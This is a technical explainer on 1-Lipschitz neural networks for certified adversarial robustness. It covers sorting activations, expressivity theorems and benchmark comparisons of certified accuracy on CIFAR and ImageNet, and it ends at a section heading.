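| AOC | BCOP kernel fused with a strided RKO kernel | Yes, if the iteration converges | 1.75× | 1.06× |
| AOL | θD^(−1/2) | No, but nearly so after training | Small | None |
| CPL | x − (2/‖θ‖²)·θσ(θᵀx + b) | No | Power iteration, two convolutions per layer | Two convolutions per layer |
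| SLL | x − 2θD⁻¹σ(θᵀx + b) | No | Column sums, two convolutions per layer | Two convolutions per layer |
| Sandwich | Aᵀσ(Bx + b), with A and B from one Cayley transform | No | Cayley transform by frequency | Fourier transforms |
| LipNeXt | X replaced with X·exp(−ηS) at each step | Yes, after each epoch's correction | At most five extra matrix products per update | None |

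## Why do these networks use sorting activations instead of ReLU?

Orthogonal layers preserve the length of a gradient, but the activations between them can still shrink it. Backpropagation through a ReLU keeps the gradient entries for neurons with positive inputs and sets the rest to zero. If half the inputs are negative and the gradient is spread equally across the neurons, its length falls by about 29% at each layer, leaving about 3% after ten layers. An ordinary network can compensate with larger weights, but the constraint on a 1-Lipschitz network prevents this. Its scores therefore change more slowly than the constraint allows, which keeps the margins small.

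### ReLU and the absolute value

In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) proved that a norm-constrained ReLU network must be linear if its gradient has length 1 at almost every input. The result applies to any network with one output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and an activation whose slope always lies between 0 and 1, as ReLU's does.

The gradient reaching the last hidden layer is the vector of output weights, whose length is at most 1. The activation multiplies each entry by a number between 0 and 1. The length can stay at 1 only if that number is 1 for every neuron with a nonzero output weight. For those neurons the activation does nothing, so the last two linear layers merge into one. The same argument applies to each earlier layer, so the whole network is a single linear function. The absolute value |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere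 except at zero, but it isn't linear, so no such network can represent it exactly.

With MaxMin in place of ReLU, a network whose layers have spectral norm 1 can compute |x|. MaxMin groups neurons in pairs and outputs the larger value in each pair, then the smaller. Suppose the first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2. This vector has length |x|, so the layer has spectral norm 1. MaxMin turns it into (|x|, −|x|)/√2. An output layer with weights (1, −1)/√2, also of norm 1, then gives |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

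With ReLU in place of MaxMin, the hidden vector is (x, 0)/√2 for positive x and (0, −x)/√2 for negative x. One entry is always zero, so ReLU discards half of the squared length. Output weights (a, b) give a slope of a/√2 for positive x and −b/√2 for negative x. Since a² + b² can't exceed 1, the steepest symmetric function is |x|/2.

More depth recovers part of the loss. A rotation turns the two ReLU outputs into the pair (|x|/2, x/2). The next ReLU layer can pass |x|/2 through unchanged, because it is never negative, and process x/2 as the first layer processed x, which yields |x|/4. A norm-1 output layer combines |x|/2 and |x|/4 into about 0.56·|x|. The theorem rules out computing |x| exactly at any depth, but it does not rule out a close approximation.

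### The loss in trained networks

Anil and colleagues compared ReLU with MaxMin, a sorting activation, on a task with a known best score. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks to maximise the difference between the output at the centre of a sphere of radius 1 and the average output on its surface. The largest difference a 1-Lipschitz function can achieve is 1, which requires a cone with slope 1 in every direction from the centre. With 128 input dimensions, ReLU networks reached 0.51 with three layers and 0.60 with seven, while MaxMin networks reached 0.87 and 0.95. With 512 dimensions, seven-layer networks reached 0.49 with ReLU and 0.88 with MaxMin.

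A similar task shows how much the activation and the linear layers each contribute. The network was trained to maximize the difference between its average output on real CIFAR-10 images and on generated ones. With ReLU and spectral normalization, the difference reached 1.12. Switching only to orthogonal weights raised it to 1.39, switching only to MaxMin raised it to 1.62, and making both changes raised it to 2.08.

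Constrained ReLU networks also lose some of their nonlinearity. Anil and colleagues trained digit classifiers with a permitted Lipschitz constant of 10. The ReLU network's observed constant was closer to 8, and up to about 10% of its neurons were positive on every training image. Such neurons preserve the gradient but act linearly on those images. In an unconstrained ReLU network, almost no neuron was positive on more than 40% of the images.

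On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, networks with orthogonal weights misclassified 1.54% of test images with ReLU and 1.25% with MaxMin, a sorting activation. Sorting does not improve accuracy in every network, though. In an unconstrained network on CIFAR-10, MaxMin reached 94.57% accuracy and ReLU reached 95.29%.

### GroupSort and its relatives

MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two. GroupSort splits a layer's neurons into groups of equal size and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so at any given input it acts as a permutation matrix, which is orthogonal. Backpropagating through it therefore reorders the gradient's entries without changing the gradient's norm. GroupSort is still nonlinear because the order depends on the input.

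Sorting the whole layer at once, called FullSort, gives the same set of functions as MaxMin. Repeatedly swapping out-of-order neighbours eventually sorts a list of any length, so several MaxMin layers can reproduce one FullSort. FullSort can also reproduce MaxMin if the biases separate the pairs' values so widely that only the two members of a pair can trade places. FullSort scored 1.00 on all the sphere tasks, but it is often harder to train. On MNIST, its error with orthogonal weights was 2.06%.

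MaxMin is also an absolute value in disguise. Hu and colleagues use this fact in LipNeXt, whose activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a share β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. To get MaxMin from β-Abs at β = 0.5, rotate a pair (x₁, x₂) to

(x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂)/√2,

take the absolute value of the first entry, and rotate back. The result is

½(x₁ + x₂ + |x₁ − x₂|) and ½(x₁ + x₂ − |x₁ − x₂|),

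which are the larger and the smaller of the two numbers. The pair (1, 5), for instance, becomes (−4, 6)/√2, then (4, 6)/√2, and finally (5, 1). The neighbouring orthogonal layers can absorb both rotations, so the two activations give networks the same expressive power.

Householder activations generalize the swap. They use a trainable unit vector v. If vᵀz is positive, they leave the input z unchanged. Otherwise, they reflect it across the plane perpendicular to v. Setting v = (1, −1)/√2 gives MaxMin. Other directions are equivalent to MaxMin with a rotation before and after it, so they add no new functions either.

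Hu and colleagues compared MaxMin with several values of β in a LipNeXt of 256 million parameters, without generated data:

| Activation | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 CRA at 36/255 | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 CRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 84.4% | 72.7% | 56.9% | 43.5% |
| β-Abs, β = 0.5 | 84.6% | 72.9% | 57.1% | 43.8% |
| β-Abs, β = 0.75 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 57.4% | 44.1% |
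| β-Abs, β = 1 | 84.3% | 72.5% | 56.5% | 43.2% |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy at β = 1 to every channel folding, which leaves none that can carry a signal through unchanged. But the accuracies all fall within less than one percentage point of each other. MaxMin and β = 0.5 differ by 0.2 to 0.3 points although they represent the same functions, so differences of that size reflect training rather than expressive power. The comparison doesn't include ReLU.

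### Which functions can the networks approximate?

MaxMin networks can do more than represent |x|. Anil and colleagues also proved that they can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, as closely as desired, on any closed and bounded set of inputs. However, the theorem uses a different constraint from the spectral norm. For Euclidean input distances, it requires each row of the first weight matrix to have length at most 1. In every later matrix, the absolute values in each row must add up to at most 1 (a limit on the matrix's ∞-norm).

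The proof approximates the target function f by combining simpler functions. For any two inputs x and y, some network in the class matches f at both, since a linear function can do so. If x is fixed, each choice of y gives such a network, and the minimum of some finite set of these networks stays below f + ε everywhere and still equals f at x. Repeating this for a suitable finite set of inputs x and taking the maximum of the results gives a function within ε of f. The class therefore only needs to be able to form maxima and minima. It can do this by running two networks side by side in one larger network, with MaxMin applied to their outputs at the end.

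Running networks side by side is the step that fails under the spectral norm. If both networks receive the full input, their first matrices are stacked on top of each other, and two matrices of norm 1 can form a stack of norm √2. A zigzag function shows the difference. It rises with slope 1 up to x = −½, falls with slope −1 until x = ½, and then rises again:

N(x) = max(min(x + 1, −x), x − 1).

A network under the ∞-norm constraint can compute x + 1, −x and x − 1 in its first layer and then compare them. Each row of that layer's weight matrix has length 1, but the matrix has a spectral norm of √3.

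Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, proved that no MaxMin network with spectral norms of at most 1 equals N on the whole number line. MaxMin amounts to an absolute value, and the network is linear up to the first absolute value whose input changes sign. That input therefore equals θ·(x − x₀) for some nonzero θ, so its absolute value is the same at x₀ − δ/2 and x₀ + δ/2. The squared distance between the network's hidden vectors at these two points is then at most (1 − θ²)δ², and no later layer can increase it. But N rises by δ − 2 between the same points when δ is large, and (δ − 2)² exceeds (1 − θ²)δ² for large enough δ, so the network cannot equal N.

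The argument requires inputs that can be arbitrarily far apart, but pixel values are bounded. Prach and Lampert also trained small networks to fit the zigzag function N between −3 and 3. After 1,000 passes through the data, the MaxMin network still visibly failed to fit it. This is weaker evidence than a proof because they tried only one network size (three layers, 40 neurons wide), with almost-orthogonal layers. Anil and colleagues had left open whether spectrally constrained GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, and reported finding none that the networks couldn't approximate in practice.

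In *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau (2021) proved that, under the same row constraints, GroupSort networks can represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function exactly, not just approximately. If the function has m pieces on convex regions, a depth of 2⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 is enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. Larger groups reduce the required depth because each sort compares more values.

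The experiments used orthogonalized weights, which makes the networks closer to those used in practice. Networks of width 50 and depth 20 reproduced a 32-piece function almost perfectly. When fitted to noisy samples of a sine curve, an unconstrained ReLU network overfitted and reached a Lipschitz constant of about 2.7. The Lipschitz constant of a constrained ReLU network stayed far below the permitted value of 1, and the network predicted worse than one with GroupSort.

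### ReLU inside residual layers

ReLU does work inside a suitable residual layer, such as the convex potential layer. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, studied layers of the form

x − τWᵀσ(Wx + b),

where σ is ReLU and τ is at most 2/‖W‖². With τ = 2, b = 0 and the single row W = (−1, 1)/√2, the layer maps (x₁, x₂) to

(x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)).

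The layer swaps the two numbers if x₂ is larger and otherwise leaves them unchanged, so it is exactly MaxMin. ReLU causes problems in feed-forward networks because they apply it to each neuron and discard the original value, which the residual layer keeps.

Murari and colleagues used these maxima and minima to prove that such networks can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function. Their theorem requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz but doesn't separately limit the norm of the first linear layer, which widens the input. The theorem doesn't cover practical versions, which limit that norm to 1. They therefore proposed a second design with explicit constraints on every layer and a width of only d + 3 for d input values. It carries a copy of the input through the network and uses the three extra neurons to compare linear pieces one at a time. This design computes only 1-Lipschitz functions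 and can also approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function.

The theory is less complete for classifiers, which output a list of scores. One can train a separate scalar network for each class and run them in parallel, but the Lipschitz bound for the whole list then grows. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026), a paper on solving differential equations, gives the factor as the square root of the number of outputs, or about 3.2 for ten classes and 32 for a thousand. The effect on certification is smaller. If each score is 1-Lipschitz by itself, a margin M certifies a radius of M/2, compared with M/√2 for a network that is 1-Lipschitz as a whole.

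Murari and colleagues extended their first theorem to functions with several outputs, but the networks in the extended version are not guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz. They left a version with that guarantee for future research.

### A stronger obstacle for ℓ∞ perturbations

The choice of activation matters more when an attacker may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. Distance is then measured by the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change in any single pixel. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2022 that networks made of norm-bounded linear layers and activations that act on each neuron separately lose expressive power in this setting, even with two inputs.

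These networks can compute max(x₁, x₂) with a sorting activation but not with ReLU. Let p be the change in a neuron's value when the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and q the change when it moves from (0, 0) to (0, 1). In the first layer, |p| + |q| is at most 1 because the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to at most 1. ReLU, like any activation these networks use that acts on one neuron at a time, can't increase |p| or |q|. Later layers have the same limit on their weights, so |p| + |q| is still at most 1 at the output. For max(x₁, x₂), both changes are 1, so the sum is 2. A network with such activations must therefore be wrong by at least ¼ on at least one of the three inputs, however deep it is. GroupSort avoids this limit because it compares neurons' values with each other, and MaxMin outputs the maximum directly.

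The argument doesn't carry over to the Euclidean norm, because rotations have a Euclidean norm of 1 and the constraint allows them. A rotation sends the two movements (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, −1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the second coordinate makes them coincide, and a norm-1 output layer then gives 1 for both. An absolute value can therefore replace MaxMin in a Euclidean network. It can't in an ℓ∞ network, because the same rotation has an ∞-norm of √2, which exceeds the limit of 1.

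### From expressive power to test accuracy

The positive theorems show that, in the settings they cover, these networks can in principle approximate any scalar 1-Lipschitz function. They don't bound the accuracy gap, because a suitable network may be too large to build, training may not find it, and the function that fits the training images may fail on new ones. Size alone makes these guarantees impractical. Tanielian and colleagues' size bound for approximating a general function of d inputs has an exponent of d², which is about 9.4 million for a CIFAR image.

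Negative results such as the one for the zigzag need not matter for accuracy either. A classifier only has to give the correct class the highest score by a sufficient margin, and many different functions can do this on the same images. The direct test is to give a network a more expressive activation and see whether its certified accuracy rises.

Prach and Lampert ran this test with the N-activation, which turns the zigzag itself into an activation with two trainable turning points:

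- x − 2θ₁ for x ≤ θ₁
- −x for θ₁ ≤ x ≤ θ₂
- x − 2θ₂ for x ≥ θ₂

Setting both turning points to zero gives the identity, and moving θ₁ towards minus infinity with θ₂ = 0 gives the absolute value. Networks with this activation can provably represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function of one variable, even under the spectral norm constraint.

Prach and Lampert then replaced MaxMin with it in networks with AOL, CPL and SOC layers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with smaller pictures. CRA at 36/255 rose in seven of the nine combinations of layer and dataset, but the changes ranged only from −0.6 to +0.9 percentage points. They conclude that the missing expressive power is not that important in practice. This suggests that MaxMin is not a major cause of the gap, at least in networks of the size they trained. The experiment doesn't test limits that both activations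 share.

The starting values of the turning points made a much larger difference, even though they didn't change which functions the network could represent. With AOL layers on CIFAR-10, CRA at 36/255 was 60.7% when half of the activations started as absolute values and half as identities, which is MaxMin up to a rotation. It was 56.8% with random starting values and 51.2% when every activation started as the identity.

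## How large is the accuracy gap on CIFAR and ImageNet?

The accuracy gap at a given radius is the clean accuracy of an unconstrained network minus the CRA of a 1-Lipschitz network at that radius. On CIFAR-10, the best 1-Lipschitz network trained without extra images generated by a diffusion model reaches 85.0% clean accuracy and a CRA of 73.2% at 36/255. An ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 93% clean accuracy, so the gap is about 20 percentage points. On ImageNet, the best 1-Lipschitz network reaches 57.0% clean accuracy and a CRA of 41.2%, and the gap is roughly 35 to 48 points, depending on the unconstrained network used for comparison.

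The gap has two parts:

gap = (unconstrained clean accuracy − 1-Lipschitz clean accuracy) + (1-Lipschitz clean accuracy − CRA).

The first bracket is the clean gap, the accuracy lost on unmodified images. The second is the certification drop, the share of images that the 1-Lipschitz network classifies correctly but can't certify at the radius. On CIFAR-10, the clean gap is 8.0 points and the certification drop is 11.8 points. The certification drop may overstate the real loss, because CRA is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

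The error ratio is the 1-Lipschitz network's error rate divided by the unconstrained network's. It shows how much the errors grow, which the gap in percentage points doesn't. Drops in accuracy from 93% to 85% and from 60% to 52% are both 8 points, but the first more than doubles the number of errors and the second raises it by a fifth. For certified accuracy, an image counts as an error if the network misclassifies it or can't certify it.

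The gap compares a certified figure with an uncertified one because ordinary networks have no useful certificates. They also lose most of their accuracy under attack. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) ran AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, on a ResNet-18 with 92.95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. At a distance of 0.5, its accuracy fell to 0.28%, while one of their Lipschitz-constrained networks was still 53.0% accurate.

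### Results on the four datasets

LipNeXt, from early 2026, still has the highest CRA figures at 36/255. Brau and colleagues name no newer certified image classifier in their October 2026 tutorial. LiST appeared in July 2026, but its highest CRA on CIFAR-10 at that radius is 63.1%, about ten points below LipNeXt's.

In the tables below, the LipNeXt figures come from Hu and colleagues and the BRONet figures from Lai and colleagues. Parameters are in millions (M) or billions (B), accuracies are percentages, and each column headed by a radius gives the CRA at that radius.

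The first table covers CIFAR-10:

| Network | Generated data | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | No | 21M | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| LOT | No | 18M | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
| AOL | No | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | No | 236M | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | No | 83M | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | No | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
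| LipNeXt | No | 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | No | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | Yes | 68M | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | Yes | 512M | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Among networks trained without generated data, CRA at 36/255 has risen by 11.8 points since the Cayley design of 2021. Progress at larger radii is less clear, and no single network is best at every radius. AOL from 2022 still has the highest CRA of these networks at 108/255, although its clean accuracy is 13.4 points below that of the larger LipNeXt. The smaller LipNeXt certifies more images than the larger one at 72/255 and 108/255.

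CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and the same number of training images:

| Network | Generated data | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | No | 21M | 43.3 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| LOT | No | 18M | 48.8 | 35.2 | 24.3 | 16.2 |
| AOL | No | 136M | 43.7 | 33.7 | 26.3 | 20.7 |
| SLL | No | 236M | 47.8 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 22.2 |
| LiResNet | No | 83M | 53.0 | 40.2 | 28.3 | 19.2 |
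| BRONet | No | 68M | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| LipNeXt | No | 64M | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| LipNeXt | No | 256M | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| BRONet | Yes | 68M | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| LipNeXt | Yes | 512M | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |

Here LipNeXt's lead at 36/255 is larger, 3.9 points over BRONet, but at 108/255 it only ties with SLL. Accuracy in the last row falls by 8.4 points from 0 to 36/255 and by 16.0 points from 36/255 to 72/255, while every other network in the table loses the most in the first step, so the 55.2% may be worth rechecking.

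Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and pictures of 64 × 64 pixels. None of these networks used generated data:

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLL | 1.1B | 32.1 | 23.2 | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| Sandwich | 39M | 33.4 | 24.7 | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| LiResNet | 83M | 40.9 | 26.2 | 15.7 | 8.9 |
| BRONet | 75M | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
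| LipNeXt | 256M | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

LipNeXt leads at every radius on this dataset, and even its smaller version does better than an SLL network with 17 times as many parameters.

ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images. A dash means that the source gives no figure. AOC is the adaptive orthogonal convolution, in the version that its designers tuned for robustness:

| Network | Generated data | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
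|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOC | No | 53M | 42.1 | 26.3 | – | – | – |
| LiResNet | No | 98M | 47.3 | 35.3 | 25.1 | 16.9 | – |
| BRONet | No | 86M | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 | – |
| LipNeXt | No | 1B | 55.9 | 40.3 | – | – | – |
| LipNeXt | No | 2B | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| BRONet | Yes | 86M | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 | – |
| LiResNet, trained for radius 1 | No | 51M | 18.8 | – | – | – | 14.2 |
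| LipNeXt, trained for radius 1 | No | 1B | 40.2 | – | – | – | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt, trained for radius 1 | No | 2B | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

### Which rows are comparable?

The two LipNeXt networks with two billion parameters have the same architecture and training images, but their clean accuracies differ by 16 points because Hu and colleagues trained them for different radii. They set the largest radius used in training to 1.5 times the test radius, which gives 54/255 (about 0.21) for one network and 1.5 for the other. Training for a large radius favors large margins on the images where the network can achieve them, at the expense of images that it could classify only with a small margin. The 57.0% clean accuracy and the 22.4% CRA at radius 1 come from different networks.

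AOL's lead at 108/255 on CIFAR-10 comes with low clean accuracy, so it may be due more to training that favors large margins than to a better layer. A fair comparison between designs needs networks trained for the same radius, or the full curve of CRA against radius for each design.

Training data also affects the margin between models. At 36/255 on ImageNet, the larger LipNeXt beats BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses generated data, but by only 0.5 points when BRONet alone trains with two million generated images. LipNeXt also has 23 times as many parameters, so neither difference isolates the effect of its design.

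Published figures for the same design don't always agree. For the largest SLL network on CIFAR-10, Lai and colleagues report 64.8% CRA at 36/255, whereas *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* reports 65.8%. For LiResNet on ImageNet, that paper and Hu and colleagues both report 45.6% clean accuracy and 35.0% CRA, but one lists 86 million parameters and the other 51 million. Lai and colleagues report 47.3% clean accuracy and 35.3% CRA, with 98 million parameters.

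Small differences also mean little because the test sets are finite. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a CRA near 70% has a standard error of about 0.46 points from sampling alone. The 0.6-point difference between BRONet and the smaller LipNeXt is therefore weak evidence that either is better.

A software error may have inflated some older CRA figures for networks that used the Householder activation. In *Orthogonium*, a library of 1-Lipschitz layers, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) tested published code and found that the original version of this activation lacked a factor of 1/√2, so it could magnify distances by √2. One such layer can overstate a certified radius by up to 41%, and the errors of several layers can multiply. LipNeXt uses the β-Abs activation instead.

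### The gap against similar networks

The fairest reference is an unconstrained network of similar design and size, trained on the same images. Chiron and colleagues come closest to this on CIFAR-10, where they adapted ResNet-18 for both the constrained and unconstrained networks. Their method adjusts the Lipschitz constant during training until the network's confidence matches its accuracy. Their constrained network with the highest CRA reached 76.9% clean accuracy and 63.1% CRA at 36/255. Its clean accuracy is 16.0 points below that of the ordinary ResNet-18, and its certification drop is 13.9 points.

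The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt roughly halves that gap in clean accuracy, to 8.0 points, but it has about 20 times as many parameters as a ResNet-18, so the comparison favors the 1-Lipschitz network.

Part of the clean gap comes from robust training, which lowers the clean accuracy of unconstrained networks too. When Chiron and colleagues trained the ordinary ResNet-18 on adversarial examples, its clean accuracy fell by 6.0 points, to 87.0%. A 1-Lipschitz network tuned for accuracy alone can reach 91.5% on CIFAR-10, but it then certifies no images at 36/255.

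LipNeXt reaches 92.7% clean accuracy with generated data, close to the ResNet-18's 92.95%. Because LipNeXt trained on millions of generated images as well as the 50,000 original ones, while the ResNet-18 saw only the originals, these figures don't show that the clean gap has closed. Measured against this ResNet-18, LipNeXt would still have a total gap of 11.3 points, nearly all of it certification drop.

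*MAPS* (2026), a study that probes standard vision models, lists the accuracy of many unconstrained networks trained on ImageNet's own images. ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, reaches 84.06% with 88.6 million parameters, almost the same size as BRONet. ResNet-50, an older design, reaches 76.13% with 25.6 million. The choice of reference network therefore changes the ImageNet gap by about 8 points, roughly the size of the whole clean gap on CIFAR-10.

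ConvNeXt-Base is the more natural reference for current designs because Hu and colleagues drew on ConvNeXt when they designed LipNeXt. Its accuracy is not exceptional, since *LiAuto-MindViT*, a network from September 2026 with 36.8 million parameters, has a reported accuracy of 83.9%, which is nearly the same.

All the 1-Lipschitz networks in the next table trained without generated data, and the gaps are in percentage points at 36/255:

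| Dataset | 1-Lipschitz network | Unconstrained network | Clean gap | Clean error ratio | Certification drop | Total gap | Certified error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LiST, ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 16.0 | 3.3 | 13.9 | 29.9 | 5.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 256M | ResNet-18 | 8.0 | 2.1 | 11.8 | 19.8 | 3.8 |
| ImageNet | BRONet, 86M | ConvNeXt-Base | 34.8 | 3.2 | 11.7 | 46.5 | 3.9 |
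| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2B | ConvNeXt-Base | 27.1 | 2.7 | 15.8 | 42.9 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2B | ResNet-50 | 19.1 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 34.9 | 2.5 |

BRONet and ConvNeXt-Base are the closest match on ImageNet. BRONet misclassifies about three times as many images as ConvNeXt-Base, and three quarters of its total accuracy gap exists before certification is required. For LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, however, the drop from certification is the larger part of the gap.

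LipNeXt's 57.0% accuracy on ImageNet is about half a percentage point above the 56.52% that *MAPS* lists for AlexNet, one of the earliest deep networks for that dataset. LipNeXt has about 33 times as many parameters, but AlexNet offers no useful guarantee.

Neither Hu and colleagues nor Lai and colleagues include an unconstrained network in their main results, so their figures for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet show only the certification drop, which is 13.3 and 10.5 points respectively for the larger LipNeXt. The clean gap can't exceed 42.6 points on CIFAR-100 or 54.5 on Tiny-ImageNet, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

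### The gap against the best models

The most accurate image classifiers learn from far more images than ImageNet contains. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% accuracy on ImageNet for a model trained on two other large image datasets. This result uses linear probing, which keeps the trained network fixed and trains only a linear layer on top to predict the ImageNet classes. Training the whole network further on ImageNet might raise the accuracy, so 89.3% is a cautious estimate of what the best models can do.

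Against this model, LipNeXt with two billion parameters has a clean gap of 32.3 points and misclassifies 4.0 times as many images. With the certification drop included, the total gap is 48.1 points and the error ratio is 5.5. These figures measure how much accuracy a user gives up today by choosing a guarantee. They are a less accurate measure of the effect of the Lipschitz constraint, because the extra pretraining data account for some of the difference. ConvNeXt-Base had no such data and is only 5.2 points behind the pretrained model, so most of LipNeXt's gap remains when the training images are the same.

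The largest possible gap is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where a perfect classifier would beat LipNeXt by 15.0 points in clean accuracy and 26.8 points in CRA. The error ratio, however, grows without limit as the reference accuracy approaches 100%.

### Why more classes make the gap wider

The clean accuracy gap is much larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 in percentage points, but not as a ratio of error rates. ResNet-18 reaches 92.95% on CIFAR-10 and 69.76% on ImageNet. BRONet trails it by about 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet, but its error rate is 2.6 times ResNet-18's on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 times on ImageNet. Because ResNet-18 already misclassifies 30% of ImageNet images, even a modest relative increase in errors lowers accuracy by many points. Part of the larger gap on ImageNet therefore comes from the dataset being harder for every network.

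More classes also make certification harder, because the correct class must outscore every wrong class by the required margin. There are nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100 and 999 on ImageNet. If the correct class had a 99.9% chance of outscoring each one by that margin, independently of the others, it would do so for all of them 99% of the time on CIFAR-10, 91% on CIFAR-100 and only 37% on ImageNet. Real scores are far from independent, so the actual effect is milder.

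The Lipschitz constraint itself doesn't become tighter with more classes. Suppose a network gives each image a score of m for its correct class and zero for all others. The score lists of two images from different classes are then √2·m apart, whether there are ten classes or a thousand. A 1-Lipschitz function can produce these scores on a given set of images if any two images from different classes are at least √2·m apart. The certified radius is m/√2, half of that distance. However, images from different classes can be closer together when there are more classes. An image's nearest neighbour from another class is likely to be closer in a dataset that separates breeds of dog than in one that only separates dogs from ships.

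Hu and colleagues trained the billion-parameter LipNeXt for radius 1 on all of ImageNet and on a random selection of 400 classes. It reached 40.2% clean accuracy and 21.1% CRA with 1,000 classes, and 51.7% and 30.0% with 400. The drop from clean accuracy to CRA was larger with 400 classes, 21.7 points against 19.1, because there was more clean accuracy to lose. But the network also certified a larger share of the images it classified correctly, 58% with 400 classes against 52% with 1,000.

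This share also allows a comparison across datasets. Lai and colleagues report CRA at three radii for a single BRONet on each dataset, and without generated data it certifies these shares of the images that it classifies correctly:

| Dataset | Classes | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87% | 70% | 52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 74% | 54% | 37% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 70% | 46% | 29% |
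| ImageNet | 1,000 | 76% | 57% | 40% |

The share falls sharply from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, which are similar datasets apart from the number of classes. It rises again on ImageNet, despite the thousand classes. Image size probably explains part of this. Enlarging a 32 × 32 picture to 224 × 224 by turning each pixel into a 7 × 7 block multiplies the distance between any two pictures by seven. A radius of 36/255 is then only a seventh as large relative to those distances, so it is a milder requirement on ImageNet, which hides some of the effect of the additional classes. ImageNet also has about 1,300 training images per class, compared with 500 for CIFAR-100, which probably helps too.

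### Why a larger radius makes the gap wider

How fast a network's CRA falls as the radius grows depends on how its margins are distributed. Lai and colleagues measured the certified radii of a CIFAR-100 network trained with their own loss. The median was 0.284, almost 72/255, and the standard deviation was about as large. Many images therefore had radii close to zero, while a few had very large ones. The median presumably covers only correctly classified images, since it would be lower if it included the almost half of the test set that the networks misclassify. This is consistent with the table above, in which BRONet certifies 54% of its correct CIFAR-100 predictions at 72/255.

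The largest radius in the tables, 1, is about seven times 36/255 and requires a margin of 1.41 instead of 0.2. A network trained for 36/255 would have few margins that large, so Hu and colleagues trained a separate one for radius 1. The total gap between the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt and ConvNeXt-Base grows from 42.9 points at radius 36/255 to 61.7 at radius 1. Of the additional 18.8 points, 16.0 come from lower clean accuracy and 2.8 from a larger certification drop.

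At radius 1, LipNeXt's CRA of 22.4% is still 8.2 points above LiResNet's, and its clean accuracy is more than twice as high. Radius 1 is also a common setting for randomized smoothing, but the certified figures from that method are not directly comparable because its guarantees are probabilistic and, according to Hu and colleagues, most evaluations cover at most 1,000 test images.

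## How closely do certified figures match true robustness?

The certification drop includes both images that an attacker could flip and robust images that the certificate fails to cover. Attacks help to separate them, because an adversarial example found within the radius proves that the image is not robust. For the same network and radius, accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and CRA is a lower bound.

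### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

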